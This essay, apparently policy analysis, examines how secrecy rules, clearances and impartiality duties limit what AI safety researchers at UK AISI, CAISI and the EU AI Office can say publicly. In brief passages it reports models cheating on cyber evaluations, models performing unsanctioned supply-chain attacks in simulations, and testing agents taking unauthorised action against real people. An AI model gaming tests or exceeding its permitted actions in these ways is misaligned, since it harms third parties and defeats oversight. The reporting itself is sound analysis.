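Suppose Ines works at UK AISI and has tested a company's new model on a simulated break-in to a corporate network. Three statements she might want to make in public illustrate the limits on her speech.

The first sentence is "this model completed this test". Saying it would not breach impartiality, because it favours no party and the result would be the same under any government. She still needs clearance, and her managers may refuse for non-political reasons, such as the developer's confidentiality or the risk of helping attackers. Repeating the result should be safe once the institute has published it. On a strict reading, though, the Management Code still requires clearance if she is speaking publicly about her work, and whether she needs to ask each time depends on what her department has delegated.

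"This trend is dangerous" combines a measurement with a judgement. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Ines could say that with clearance. To call the trend dangerous, she also has to judge how many people would misuse the models and how well companies and the state could defend themselves. An expert can reasonably make that judgement, and the institute does so in its own name. But if ministers have just said that the country is well prepared, she will sound as if she is contradicting them. No published rule defines when a risk assessment becomes a comment on government policy, so a press officer will probably decide.

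A government researcher can write "A model with these skills could let an inexperienced attacker break into a small company's network" instead of calling the model "dangerous". The specific sentence conveys most of the warning and is easier to defend as science. It is also arguably better because readers can check it.

"Parliament should pause development" is a policy demand. If Ines is in the restricted group and a pause is a matter of national political controversy, she may not say it in public, even in her own time from her personal account. The code does not define such a controversy. A pause that no party had discussed might not qualify, but relying on that would be risky because her own ministers are responsible for the subject. She can give ministers the same advice in private, provided it rests on evidence. If they adopt the policy, she could then be asked to explain it publicly.

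Ines would have little more freedom before a parliamentary committee. Under the Osmotherly Rules, long-standing Cabinet Office guidance, officials give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. They may explain a policy but should avoid debating its merits. If Ines resigned, she could call for a pause the next day, but she would still have a duty of confidentiality to the government about the test that had persuaded her.

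### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has published more, and in more detail, as it has grown. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it would publish "a select portion" of its results, restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming the tests. The policy did not explain who would decide what counted as proprietary, or whether a company could see a draft. In its founding paper, the institute had been just as vague, promising to share results "as appropriate".

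The AI Safety Institute's first results, published in May 2024, covered five models from "major labs", identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers could not tell which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Customers therefore cannot use such results to choose a safer product, though the results can support a general warning about AI.

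By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The titles and summaries on its blog had named only five of these models, though companies had published some of its other results themselves. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of tests.

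In the first ten months of 2026, the blog's titles and summaries named seven models. Three of them, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's cooperation. The other four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both work with the institute voluntarily.

In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A September post, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", reported that the model did so more often than OpenAI's earlier ones. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on. In October the institute set out the technical practices it thought AI companies most urgently needed. Officials can therefore publicly criticise a named company's model and tell the industry what to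 do, as long as they speak for the institute and have clearance.

They have also disclosed their own failures. During a routine cyber test in 2026, the institute's AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, and a later post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. The rules did not prevent this disclosure, even though it embarrassed a government department. But the institute may have had little choice, since the victims could have gone public first.

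These posts give the institute's agreed position. A researcher who thinks a published assessment is too mild or too alarming has no authorised way to say so in public. By contrast, OpenAI staff had openly criticised their company before the October dismissals.

### American officials and the First Amendment

The rules for CAISI's employees depend much more on whether they are speaking for the agency or for themselves. NIST, their parent agency, reviews its scientists' manuscripts for technical quality and policy compliance before publication. A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications forbids managers from rejecting fundamental research because of its implications for policy or budgets, a protection the British code lacks. But the order's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work and work restricted for national security, so a test of an unreleased model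 under an agreement with its developer might not qualify.

Federal scientific integrity policies also forbid officials from suppressing or distorting findings for political reasons. President Trump's May 2025 order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* directed agencies to revise these policies and called on scientists to be open about uncertainty and share their data. It also made a senior appointee chosen by the agency's head responsible for handling alleged violations, so a researcher who thought political appointees had softened her report would have to complain to that appointee.

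The Constitution gives a CAISI employee almost no protection for what she writes in official reports. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo questioning the accuracy of a search warrant affidavit. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens. A CAISI employee therefore has no First Amendment claim if the agency rewrites an evaluation she wrote or refuses to release it.

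A US government researcher's protection when speaking as a citizen comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for a letter to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour after weighing a public employee's interest in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court added that speech does not lose protection merely because the employee learned its subject matter at work.

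A CAISI tester who writes off duty that AI progress is dangerous is clearly discussing a matter of public concern. The government could argue that companies will stop giving the agency access to their models if its staff attack them in the press. A court would have to weigh that argument, and it might well side with the government if the tester had named a company whose model she was evaluating. She can't know in advance how a court would rule, so she has reason to be cautious even if she would eventually win.

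The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts political activity, which it defines as activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan candidate or a partisan group. The Act therefore doesn't restrict a federal employee from saying "Congress should pause AI development", but it does restrict saying "vote for the candidate who will pause it". Most federal employees may still urge that vote, but only off duty, away from government premises and without using their official title.

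The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In Britain, leaking a company's confidential test results would not usually be a crime.

### Officials at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its staff are regulators as well as researchers. Articles 17 and 17a of the EU Staff Regulations apply to its permanent officials and to its temporary and contract staff. Article 17 forbids them to disclose non-public information they receive at work, even after they leave. Article 17a gives them a right to freedom of expression, subject to loyalty and impartiality.

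Under Article 17a, an official who plans to publish about the EU's work must tell the institution first. The institution then has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to show that publication could seriously prejudice the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not object in that time, the official may publish. In Britain the employee needs approval, so a manager who never replies has in effect refused. The EU rule puts the burden on the employer, but a six-week wait could delay a warning about an AI model until after its release.

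Until 2004, EU officials needed permission to publish on EU matters. Bernard Connolly, a Commission economist, published a book attacking Europe's monetary union without permission in 1995, and the Commission dismissed him. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2001. Officials now have to give notice instead of seeking permission, but a senior official who attacked his own department's central policy might still lose his job for disloyalty.

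The table compares the three statements when an official makes them in her own time.

| Statement | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model completed this test" (unpublished result) | Needs clearance | Needs agency approval; may be a crime if it reveals a company's secrets | Needs authorisation |
| "This trend is dangerous" | Needs clearance if it draws on her work | Protected if the *Pickering* balance favours her | Needs notice if it concerns the EU's work |
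| "The legislature should pause development" | Barred for senior staff if the issue is politically controversial | Outside the Hatch Act; *Pickering* applies | Needs notice if it concerns the EU's work; loyalty still applies |

### Why governments want neutral testers

The strongest practical argument for neutrality is that an institute has to survive elections. A Conservative government created UK AISI in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it. If its researchers had spent the 2024 campaign attacking one party's AI policy, that party would have had a good reason to replace them. One change of government is limited evidence, especially as both parties liked the idea, but an institute rebuilt after every election would struggle to compare models over time.

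Neutrality also helps keep companies cooperating. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can stop sharing its models if it expects the testers to campaign against it. But fear of losing access gives the institute a reason to go easy on companies as well as politicians, and civil service impartiality was never designed to deal with dependence on companies.

Findings are also more persuasive when they come from people with no known position. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said of the Trends Report, "Our job is to cut through speculation with rigorous science", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A sceptical minister can dismiss a campaigner's warning more easily than the same warning from an official who has also published reassuring results. But that credibility depends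 on people believing the official would speak up if the news were bad. In a House of Lords exchange about the 2025 restrictions, recorded in Westminster Brief's *NHS, Armed Forces and Civil Service Staff*, one member argued that senior officers who became "little more than oral press releases" would lose all credibility.

### How an alarming result can become bland

Critics of these rules worry more about gradual editing than about an outright ban. Suppose Ines drafts this sentence: "In 12 of 100 simulated runs the model attacked outside systems, and we know of no safeguard that would reliably stop it." A policy official deletes the second half because it could sound like criticism of ministers for not legislating. The developer asks the institute to replace the numbers with "some" because they reveal how hard the test was. A press officer adds a line about the benefits of AI. The published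 version reads: "In some simulated runs the model took unsanctioned actions, which underlines the value of independent testing." The sentence is true and everyone had a defensible reason for their changes, but a reader would hardly guess that Ines was alarmed.

UK AISI's technical posts, such as the one on GPT-6 Astra, do not generally look like this, but the government's publicity about them comes closer. In the press release for the Trends Report, which may be all that a busy journalist or MP reads, Leung said the findings highlighted AI's "extraordinary potential" and the importance of independent evaluation. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presented the institute's work as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development".

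There appears to be no publicly documented case of ministers or managers suppressing a warning from UK AISI. There may have been nothing to suppress, but a case could also have stayed hidden, because the institute does not publish a list of the results it withholds, and an official who revealed one would be breaking the rules described here.

WIRED reported in August 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had never published a study of an October 2024 exercise in which outside testers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The study came from NIST's wider AI programme, not from the US AI Safety Institute. Anonymous sources told the magazine that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, officials withheld the findings before any new appointee had asked them to.

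Governments can also change what the public hears by changing what their researchers study. In its 2024 account of its methods, the British institute described asking a model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were not. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias. Elected ministers are entitled to set such priorities, and they could do so without censoring a paper. A researcher at the institute who disagreed could tell her managers but needed a minister's permission to tell a newspaper.

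## Security clearances and official secrecy

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. The government grants it after vetting and can withdraw it. A researcher's duty of civil service impartiality ends when she leaves UK AISI, but if she held a clearance, the secrecy duties attached to it last for life.

American officials classify information as "Confidential" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, "Secret" if the damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. Material about intelligence sources and methods may carry a further label, Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and people need separate approval to see it.

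### What an American clearance holder promises

Before seeing classified material, a person signs the US government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, also called Standard Form 312. Nearly 5 million people held clearances when the government revised the form in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Signers promise to "never divulge" classified information unless the recipient is authorised to have it or the responsible agency has given written permission. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an official before mentioning it. A signer who breaks the agreement can lose the clearance, their job and any money earned from the disclosure, and may also be prosecuted.

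Since its 2013 revision, the nondisclosure agreement that clearance holders sign has included a paragraph stating that it does not override the laws on reporting to Congress or to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. Those laws do not let them give classified information to a journalist.

Form 312 has no clause requiring people to submit their writing for approval. That requirement, called prepublication review, comes from each agency's own rules and from other agreements. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign Form 4414, which obliges them for life to submit anything that contains SCI or might derive from it, "including a work of fiction". *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, describes the rules at four agencies.

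| Agency | What current and former staff must submit | What reviewers may remove | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence on a subject where the author had classified access | Classified information | 30 days as a general rule |
| Defense Department | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Classified, export-controlled and other protected information | Authors should allow 10 working days for an article, 30 for a book |
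| National Security Agency | Anything that may not be unclassified and approved for release | Protected information | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | Sensitive intelligence information | 30 days, if resources allow |

In practice, reviews can take much longer, partly because each agency may pass a draft to others with an interest in it. Richard Immerman, a former ODNI official, waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA. He appealed and was eventually able to publish roughly 80% of what the agencies had first cut. The CIA took 11 months to review a book by Melvin Goodman, a former employee whose earlier manuscripts had typically taken less than two months. Goodman believed that all the changes the agency wanted were meant to spare it embarrassment.

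These were books, and the CIA promises to handle short, urgent pieces as quickly as it can. But an 11-month delay matters less for a history of the CIA than for a warning about a model due for release next month, which may no longer be worth reading. An author in a hurry also has a reason to accept cuts she thinks are wrong. Timothy Edgar, another former ODNI official, did so to avoid delaying his book and to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

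### Snepp and Edgar

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review, although he had promised to do so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the US Supreme Court awarded the government all his profits, which by the time of the lawsuit included about $60,000 in advances. The majority held that breaking the promise was itself the wrong. It reasoned that a former officer cannot know on his own which harmless-looking details would expose a source. Three justices dissented, arguing that the book had not harmed the confidentiality the agreement was meant to protect.

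The majority also noted that if Snepp had submitted the manuscript and he and the CIA had failed to agree on it, the CIA would have had to ask a court to stop publication. Submitting a manuscript for review therefore gives an author some protection. If she skips the review, she can lose everything she earns from the book, even if it contains no secrets. A researcher who posts a warning online for free has no profits to lose, but the government can still withdraw her clearance.

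Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and two other former officials later challenged the whole review system. The Fourth Circuit held that they could sue, because they had plausibly claimed that a reasonable fear of the rules made them write less. But it ruled against them, finding that reviewing a wide range of writing to remove a narrow part of it was a reasonable way to protect secrets. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the rules in general, a few slow reviews were not enough to win the case. A researcher who sued because an agency would not answer about one urgent article might do better, though the ruling might come too late to be useful.

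The Supreme Court declined to hear *Edgar v. Haines* in May 2022. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues in *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* that the ruling against Snepp should not decide a challenge to today's far larger system. Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* calls prepublication review "a mammoth system of prior restraint" affecting the speech of millions. For now, anyone who has signed a prepublication review agreement has to assume it is enforceable.

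### Why it is hard to challenge the loss of a clearance

A government can punish a critic who holds a security clearance by withdrawing it. Her employer can then remove her because she no longer meets the requirements of the job, rather than for what she said.

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a US Navy base that repaired nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record, convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems, not because of anything he had said. Every post at the base was sensitive, so he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether Egan could have moved to another post, but not whether the Navy's reasons were good.

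The Court said that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. An agency grants one only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so officials are supposed to refuse in doubtful cases. They may also refuse for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Many AI researchers were born abroad, and one of them would struggle to show that an official had used her family as an excuse.

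In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that officials and scholars read too much into *Egan*, a case that began as a dispute over what Congress had intended in one statute. Courts still rely on it heavily. In April 2026, another federal appeals court cited it in rejecting a former Homeland Security employee's claim that the government had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

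In December 2025, a judge ordered the Trump administration to restore the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and called its withdrawal "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). Civil liberties groups supported Zaid on appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The government brought a related appeal after losing to several law firms. Its lawyer told the court in May that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is race or religion, Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

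In August 2026 the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, saying he had disclosed sensitive information about the president's new aircraft. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue, according to the Associated Press article *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). President Trump had withdrawn the clearances of 37 other current and former officials a year earlier. Some may have deserved to lose their clearances, but outsiders can seldom check because the evidence may be classified.

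Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a lawful report to an inspector general or Congress. But the law does not cover speeches or interviews, and complaints under it go to the agency and to inspectors general.

### British vetting and the Official Secrets Act

UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists three levels of national security vetting. A Counter Terrorism Check is mainly for people who work near likely targets of terrorism or handle information useful to terrorists. Security Check clearance, which AISI calls Security Clearance, allows regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting, the most intrusive level, allows regular access to top secret material. Not every role needs vetting, and AISI states the requirements in each job advert.

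The first two levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, so a specialist who has just arrived from an American company may join the team but have to wait years before seeing its most secret results. Some of her colleagues will know things about a model that she doesn't, and she may be freer than they are to discuss it. A British official who loses a clearance can usually appeal to an independent panel, which only makes a recommendation to the department.

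The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies whether or not someone has a clearance, and prosecutors do not always have to show damage.

| Who discloses | What they disclose | Must prosecutors show damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff and people a minister has notified | Security or intelligence information | No |
| Other officials and contractors | Information on security or intelligence, defence or international relations | Yes, or that damage was likely |
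| Any official or contractor | Information likely to help someone commit a crime | Not separately: the likely crime is enough |
| Anyone else who receives such information through a leak or in confidence | Any of the above | Usually, and that they had reason to expect it |

A minister can notify someone only if their work is connected with the intelligence services. The notice lasts five years and is renewable. Once notified, a person commits an offence even by making a false statement that purports to reveal intelligence. For example, a notified UK AISI tester could break the law by falsely telling a journalist that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is terrified of a model.

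Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, if an American agency gives UK AISI its test results in confidence, their confidentiality may be enough to establish that disclosing them would probably cause damage. The Act also covers information that helps criminals, so an official who published the exact prompts that make a model plan a cyberattack could commit an offence even if the test had nothing to do with the intelligence services.

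### Why there is no public interest defence

David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave him no public interest defence. The government had considered and rejected such a defence before Parliament passed the Act.

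The judges also held that this was compatible with the right to freedom of expression, because the restriction was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a staff counsellor, the police, senior law officers or ministers. He could also have asked for permission to publish, and challenged a refusal in court. That reasoning depends on how well the alternatives work, and a researcher worried about a model's next release might not have time for a court case. A lower court had accepted that someone who disclosed a secret to prevent an imminent threat to life might have a defence of necessity, but found that Shayler's case fell far short of this. A forecast about AI would rarely be precise enough to qualify.

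The article in Counsel defends the present law by arguing that "fully informed minds" should judge the public interest, and that letting junior officials follow their own consciences is dangerous. For example, an evaluator who knows about one vulnerability may not know that engineers are already repairing it. But the best-informed people are sometimes those whose decisions would be exposed by disclosure. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns. Parliament rewrote the law on spying in 2023 but did not add the defence.

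### Which AI work is classified

Most AI research is unclassified. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, US officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company's own training methods and test results are therefore normally trade secrets, even if they are dangerous. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret no matter who works it out. Officials also may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

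Test results may be classified even if anyone can buy the model. To learn whether a chatbot gives accurate advice on building a nuclear weapon, the tester needs to know the right answers, which are secret. For this reason, Anthropic let US nuclear weapons specialists test one of its models in a top secret environment in 2024. Cyber tests also become classified if they involve a real weakness in a military network, but a test against an invented company's network can usually stay unclassified.

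CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. UK AISI works with defence and intelligence bodies but still publishes a good deal of its cyber research. Neither appears to publish a list or count of its classified tests, so readers cannot tell how much of the evidence on a model they have seen.

### Company contracts for classified use

AI companies also supply models for governments to use on classified systems. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon lets the military use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. The Google agreement says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does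 not bind the Pentagon.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google had accepted that it could not veto any use and would change its safety filters at the government's request. He called this "Shameful". He could criticise the contract's terms, but he would find it much harder to criticise what the military did under it. Another DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, said staff were asking whether their systems would be used in dangerous ways that they "cannot see or verify".

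This objection would remain even if Google dropped every non-disparagement clause. An engineer without a clearance cannot warn about a use she has never heard of. If Google sends a cleared colleague to fix a fault on the classified network, he may see the use but cannot describe it to her, even though she may know better than anyone at the Pentagon how the model fails. For example, she might learn that the model misidentifies vehicles in snow without knowing whether anyone is using it to identify vehicles.

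The Pentagon has good reasons not to tell suppliers how it uses their products. A record of what officers ask a model could reveal where they plan to operate, and companies that sell ordinary software to the military do not expect to read the military's documents. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified uses, but Google's staff have to trust that those bodies will do so and will recognise a technical failure.

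Anthropic refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a district judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally, writing that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Other companies can see that they may lose business and end up in court if they argue with the Pentagon over classified uses.

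### A warning with a classified part

Suppose Ines works at CAISI and has a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. She tests a model that anyone can buy, and in 12 of 60 runs it breaks into a simulated water treatment plant. None of this is classified. Based on these results, she estimates a 5% chance that someone will use the model in a serious attack within a year. She then learns in a classified briefing that many real plants share a flaw with her simulated one, and she raises her estimate to 40%.

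| Audience | The 12 break-ins | The flaw in real plants |
|---|---|---|
| The public, a journalist or an uncleared evaluator | Yes, once her agency approves | No |
| The model's developer | Yes, through her agency | Only cleared staff whom the government authorises |
| An inspector general | Yes | Yes, through a secure channel |
| Congress | Yes | Yes, to people the law authorises to receive it |

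Ines could try to publish the test results and leave out the flaw, but the classified part is hard to separate from the rest. Other experts who have seen only the public results put the chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If she gives her real estimate of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, her odds are nearly 13 times as high as theirs, and anyone who trusts her judgement can infer that she has seen something alarming. Her choice of a water plant as the example also suggests where to look. If she gives 5% instead, she misleads people about what she believes.

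Ines also can't safely repeat what others have already guessed. If a blogger writes that water plants probably share such a flaw, an uncleared expert can agree, but Ines may confirm the flaw by agreeing. The Fourth Circuit gave this risk of confirmation as a reason reviewers may remove information that is already public. Defense Department reviewers can also cut unclassified facts that would expose a secret when combined, and a careful technical warning consists largely of combined facts.

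Ines could have reduced the problem by writing and dating her public argument before the briefing. Her reviewers could then see which claims did not depend on the briefing, though the draft would still give the lower estimate. An uncleared colleague could rerun the tests and publish the results under his own name, as long as Ines does not steer him towards the flaw. She could also ask the agency that owns the secret to release one sentence, such as "Government information increases our concern about this model." The public would then know to take the risk more seriously, without the agency revealing the reason to attackers.

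To accept even that sentence, people must trust evidence they cannot inspect. Fewer experts can check classified evidence, so mistakes in it may last longer. Ines could be wrong about how many plants have the flaw. Her best option is probably to take the full case to officials who can get the plants repaired, and to publish the 12 break-ins once her agency approves. But if those officials do nothing, she cannot tell the public about the classified evidence they ignored.

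### Dissent inside a government AI project

In a secret government programme to build advanced AI, nearly all the evidence might be classified, and staff would depend almost entirely on internal channels to raise concerns. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Its proposals include a dissent channel that employees and contractors could use to challenge unsafe decisions.

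Some federal dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear an objection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve it, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. In that process, a three-person panel reviews the complaint, ideally with members who have the right technical expertise and work outside the complainant's chain of command. The complainant can appeal if they think the panel has not dealt with their concern. In the AI project, internal auditors could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could present the case to keep the complainant anonymous.

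Anonymity would be hard to keep. If only four people ran the test described in the complaint, their manager could probably guess who wrote it. A panel may also take weeks, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel based on the system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes letting any technical employee halt a training run at once, though keeping it stopped would require senior approval. This could lead to sabotage or false alarms, but losing an hour of training does little harm compared with an accident.

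Staff also need protection from retaliation. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, has said it is "untested" whether existing law covers people who use dissent channels. The law protects federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the law for federal employees uses the same phrase. The danger from a cracked pipe fits that description more easily than the danger from an untested AI model.

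Courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. They did so in the case of Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling a newspaper that staff shortages endangered the public. She won it back after about seven years. She could point to particular roads and the number of officers patrolling them. An AI researcher may be able to argue strongly that the harm would be severe but say very little about when or how it would happen.

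Suppose an inspector finds a gas leak that will almost certainly injure ten people this week. Her report describes a substantial and specific danger. Now suppose a researcher thinks the next training run has a 1% chance of producing a system that escapes control and injures a million people. The expected harm is 10,000 injuries, a thousand times the leak's. But her colleagues' estimates of that chance range from 0.01% to 20%, nobody can say whom the system would injure, and a lawyer could fairly call the danger speculative.

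One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if it lowered the chance only from 1% to 0.5%. Current law also protects reasonable beliefs, but the belief has to be that the evidence shows a substantial and specific danger. Under the proposal, researchers would no longer have to meet that standard.

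Almost any sincere objection to a powerful AI system could pass such a test, including a mistaken one. That would be dangerous if the protection let people send model weights or attack methods to a newspaper. It is easier to accept if the protection covers only reports to cleared recipients, such as an inspector general, the project's board or a congressional committee. A mistaken report would then take up some of the recipients' time but would not give away a secret.

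## How defence and other government scientists have been restricted

The closest precedent for a secret government AI project is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists tried to warn the government about how it planned to use the bomb, but they could do so only through internal channels.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

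By the spring of 1945, physicists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work and had time to think about what would follow. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had joined on condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level before the United States used the bomb. In June he chaired the seven-member committee that wrote the Franck Report. The report argued that no country could keep the physics secret for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. It urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb first "on the desert or a barren island".

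Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, added a covering note saying that the report overlooked the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's advisers asked four senior physicists, including Compton, whether a demonstration could end the war. On 16 June the four replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". There is no good evidence that President Truman read the report.

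The channel Franck had negotiated partly worked, since officials considered his main proposal before rejecting it. But secrecy also limited what the four people who judged it knew. One of them, Robert Oppenheimer, later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version on 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, would not let the petition circulate there. Szilard sent it through Compton to follow official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who held it until 1 August. It then went into a file in Stimson's office while Truman was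 abroad. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

None of the worried scientists attempted a public warning during the war, which would have told Japan that the bomb existed. That reason for silence no longer applied after Hiroshima. When Szilard asked to publish his petition in August 1945, army security officers classified it, although it contained moral and political argument and no technical secrets. The public did not see it for more than a decade. The Franck Report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946, after army censors had cut some passages.

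Neither document gave the collective opinion of the project's scientists, who were less united than the petition alone made them appear. In July 1945 Compton had 150 of the Chicago staff polled. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, but that option didn't specify the target, which could have been anything from an empty bay to a city. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted whatever use would be most effective militarily.

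### Information that is secret from creation

After the war, many of these scientists lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did so. The Act also created a secrecy rule that Congress kept when it rewrote the law in 1954. Under this rule, all information about designing or making nuclear weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate energy is "restricted data" until the government declassifies it.

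Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary classification requires an official's decision. Read literally, the Act forbids a student from publishing a bomb design she worked out on her own. If a similar law covered AI, the 40 edited logs that Ines, the hypothetical researcher, found would have been secret from the moment the model wrote them, no matter who owned the model.

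In 1979 the government used the rule against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wanted to show that secrecy kept Americans from properly debating nuclear weapons. He had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopedias, public documents and interviews, with no access to classified material. The magazine sent his draft article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department said the draft contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

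Judge Robert Warren blocked the article's publication in March. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb. But he reasoned that wrongly blocking it would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September a newspaper in Madison, the magazine's home city, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

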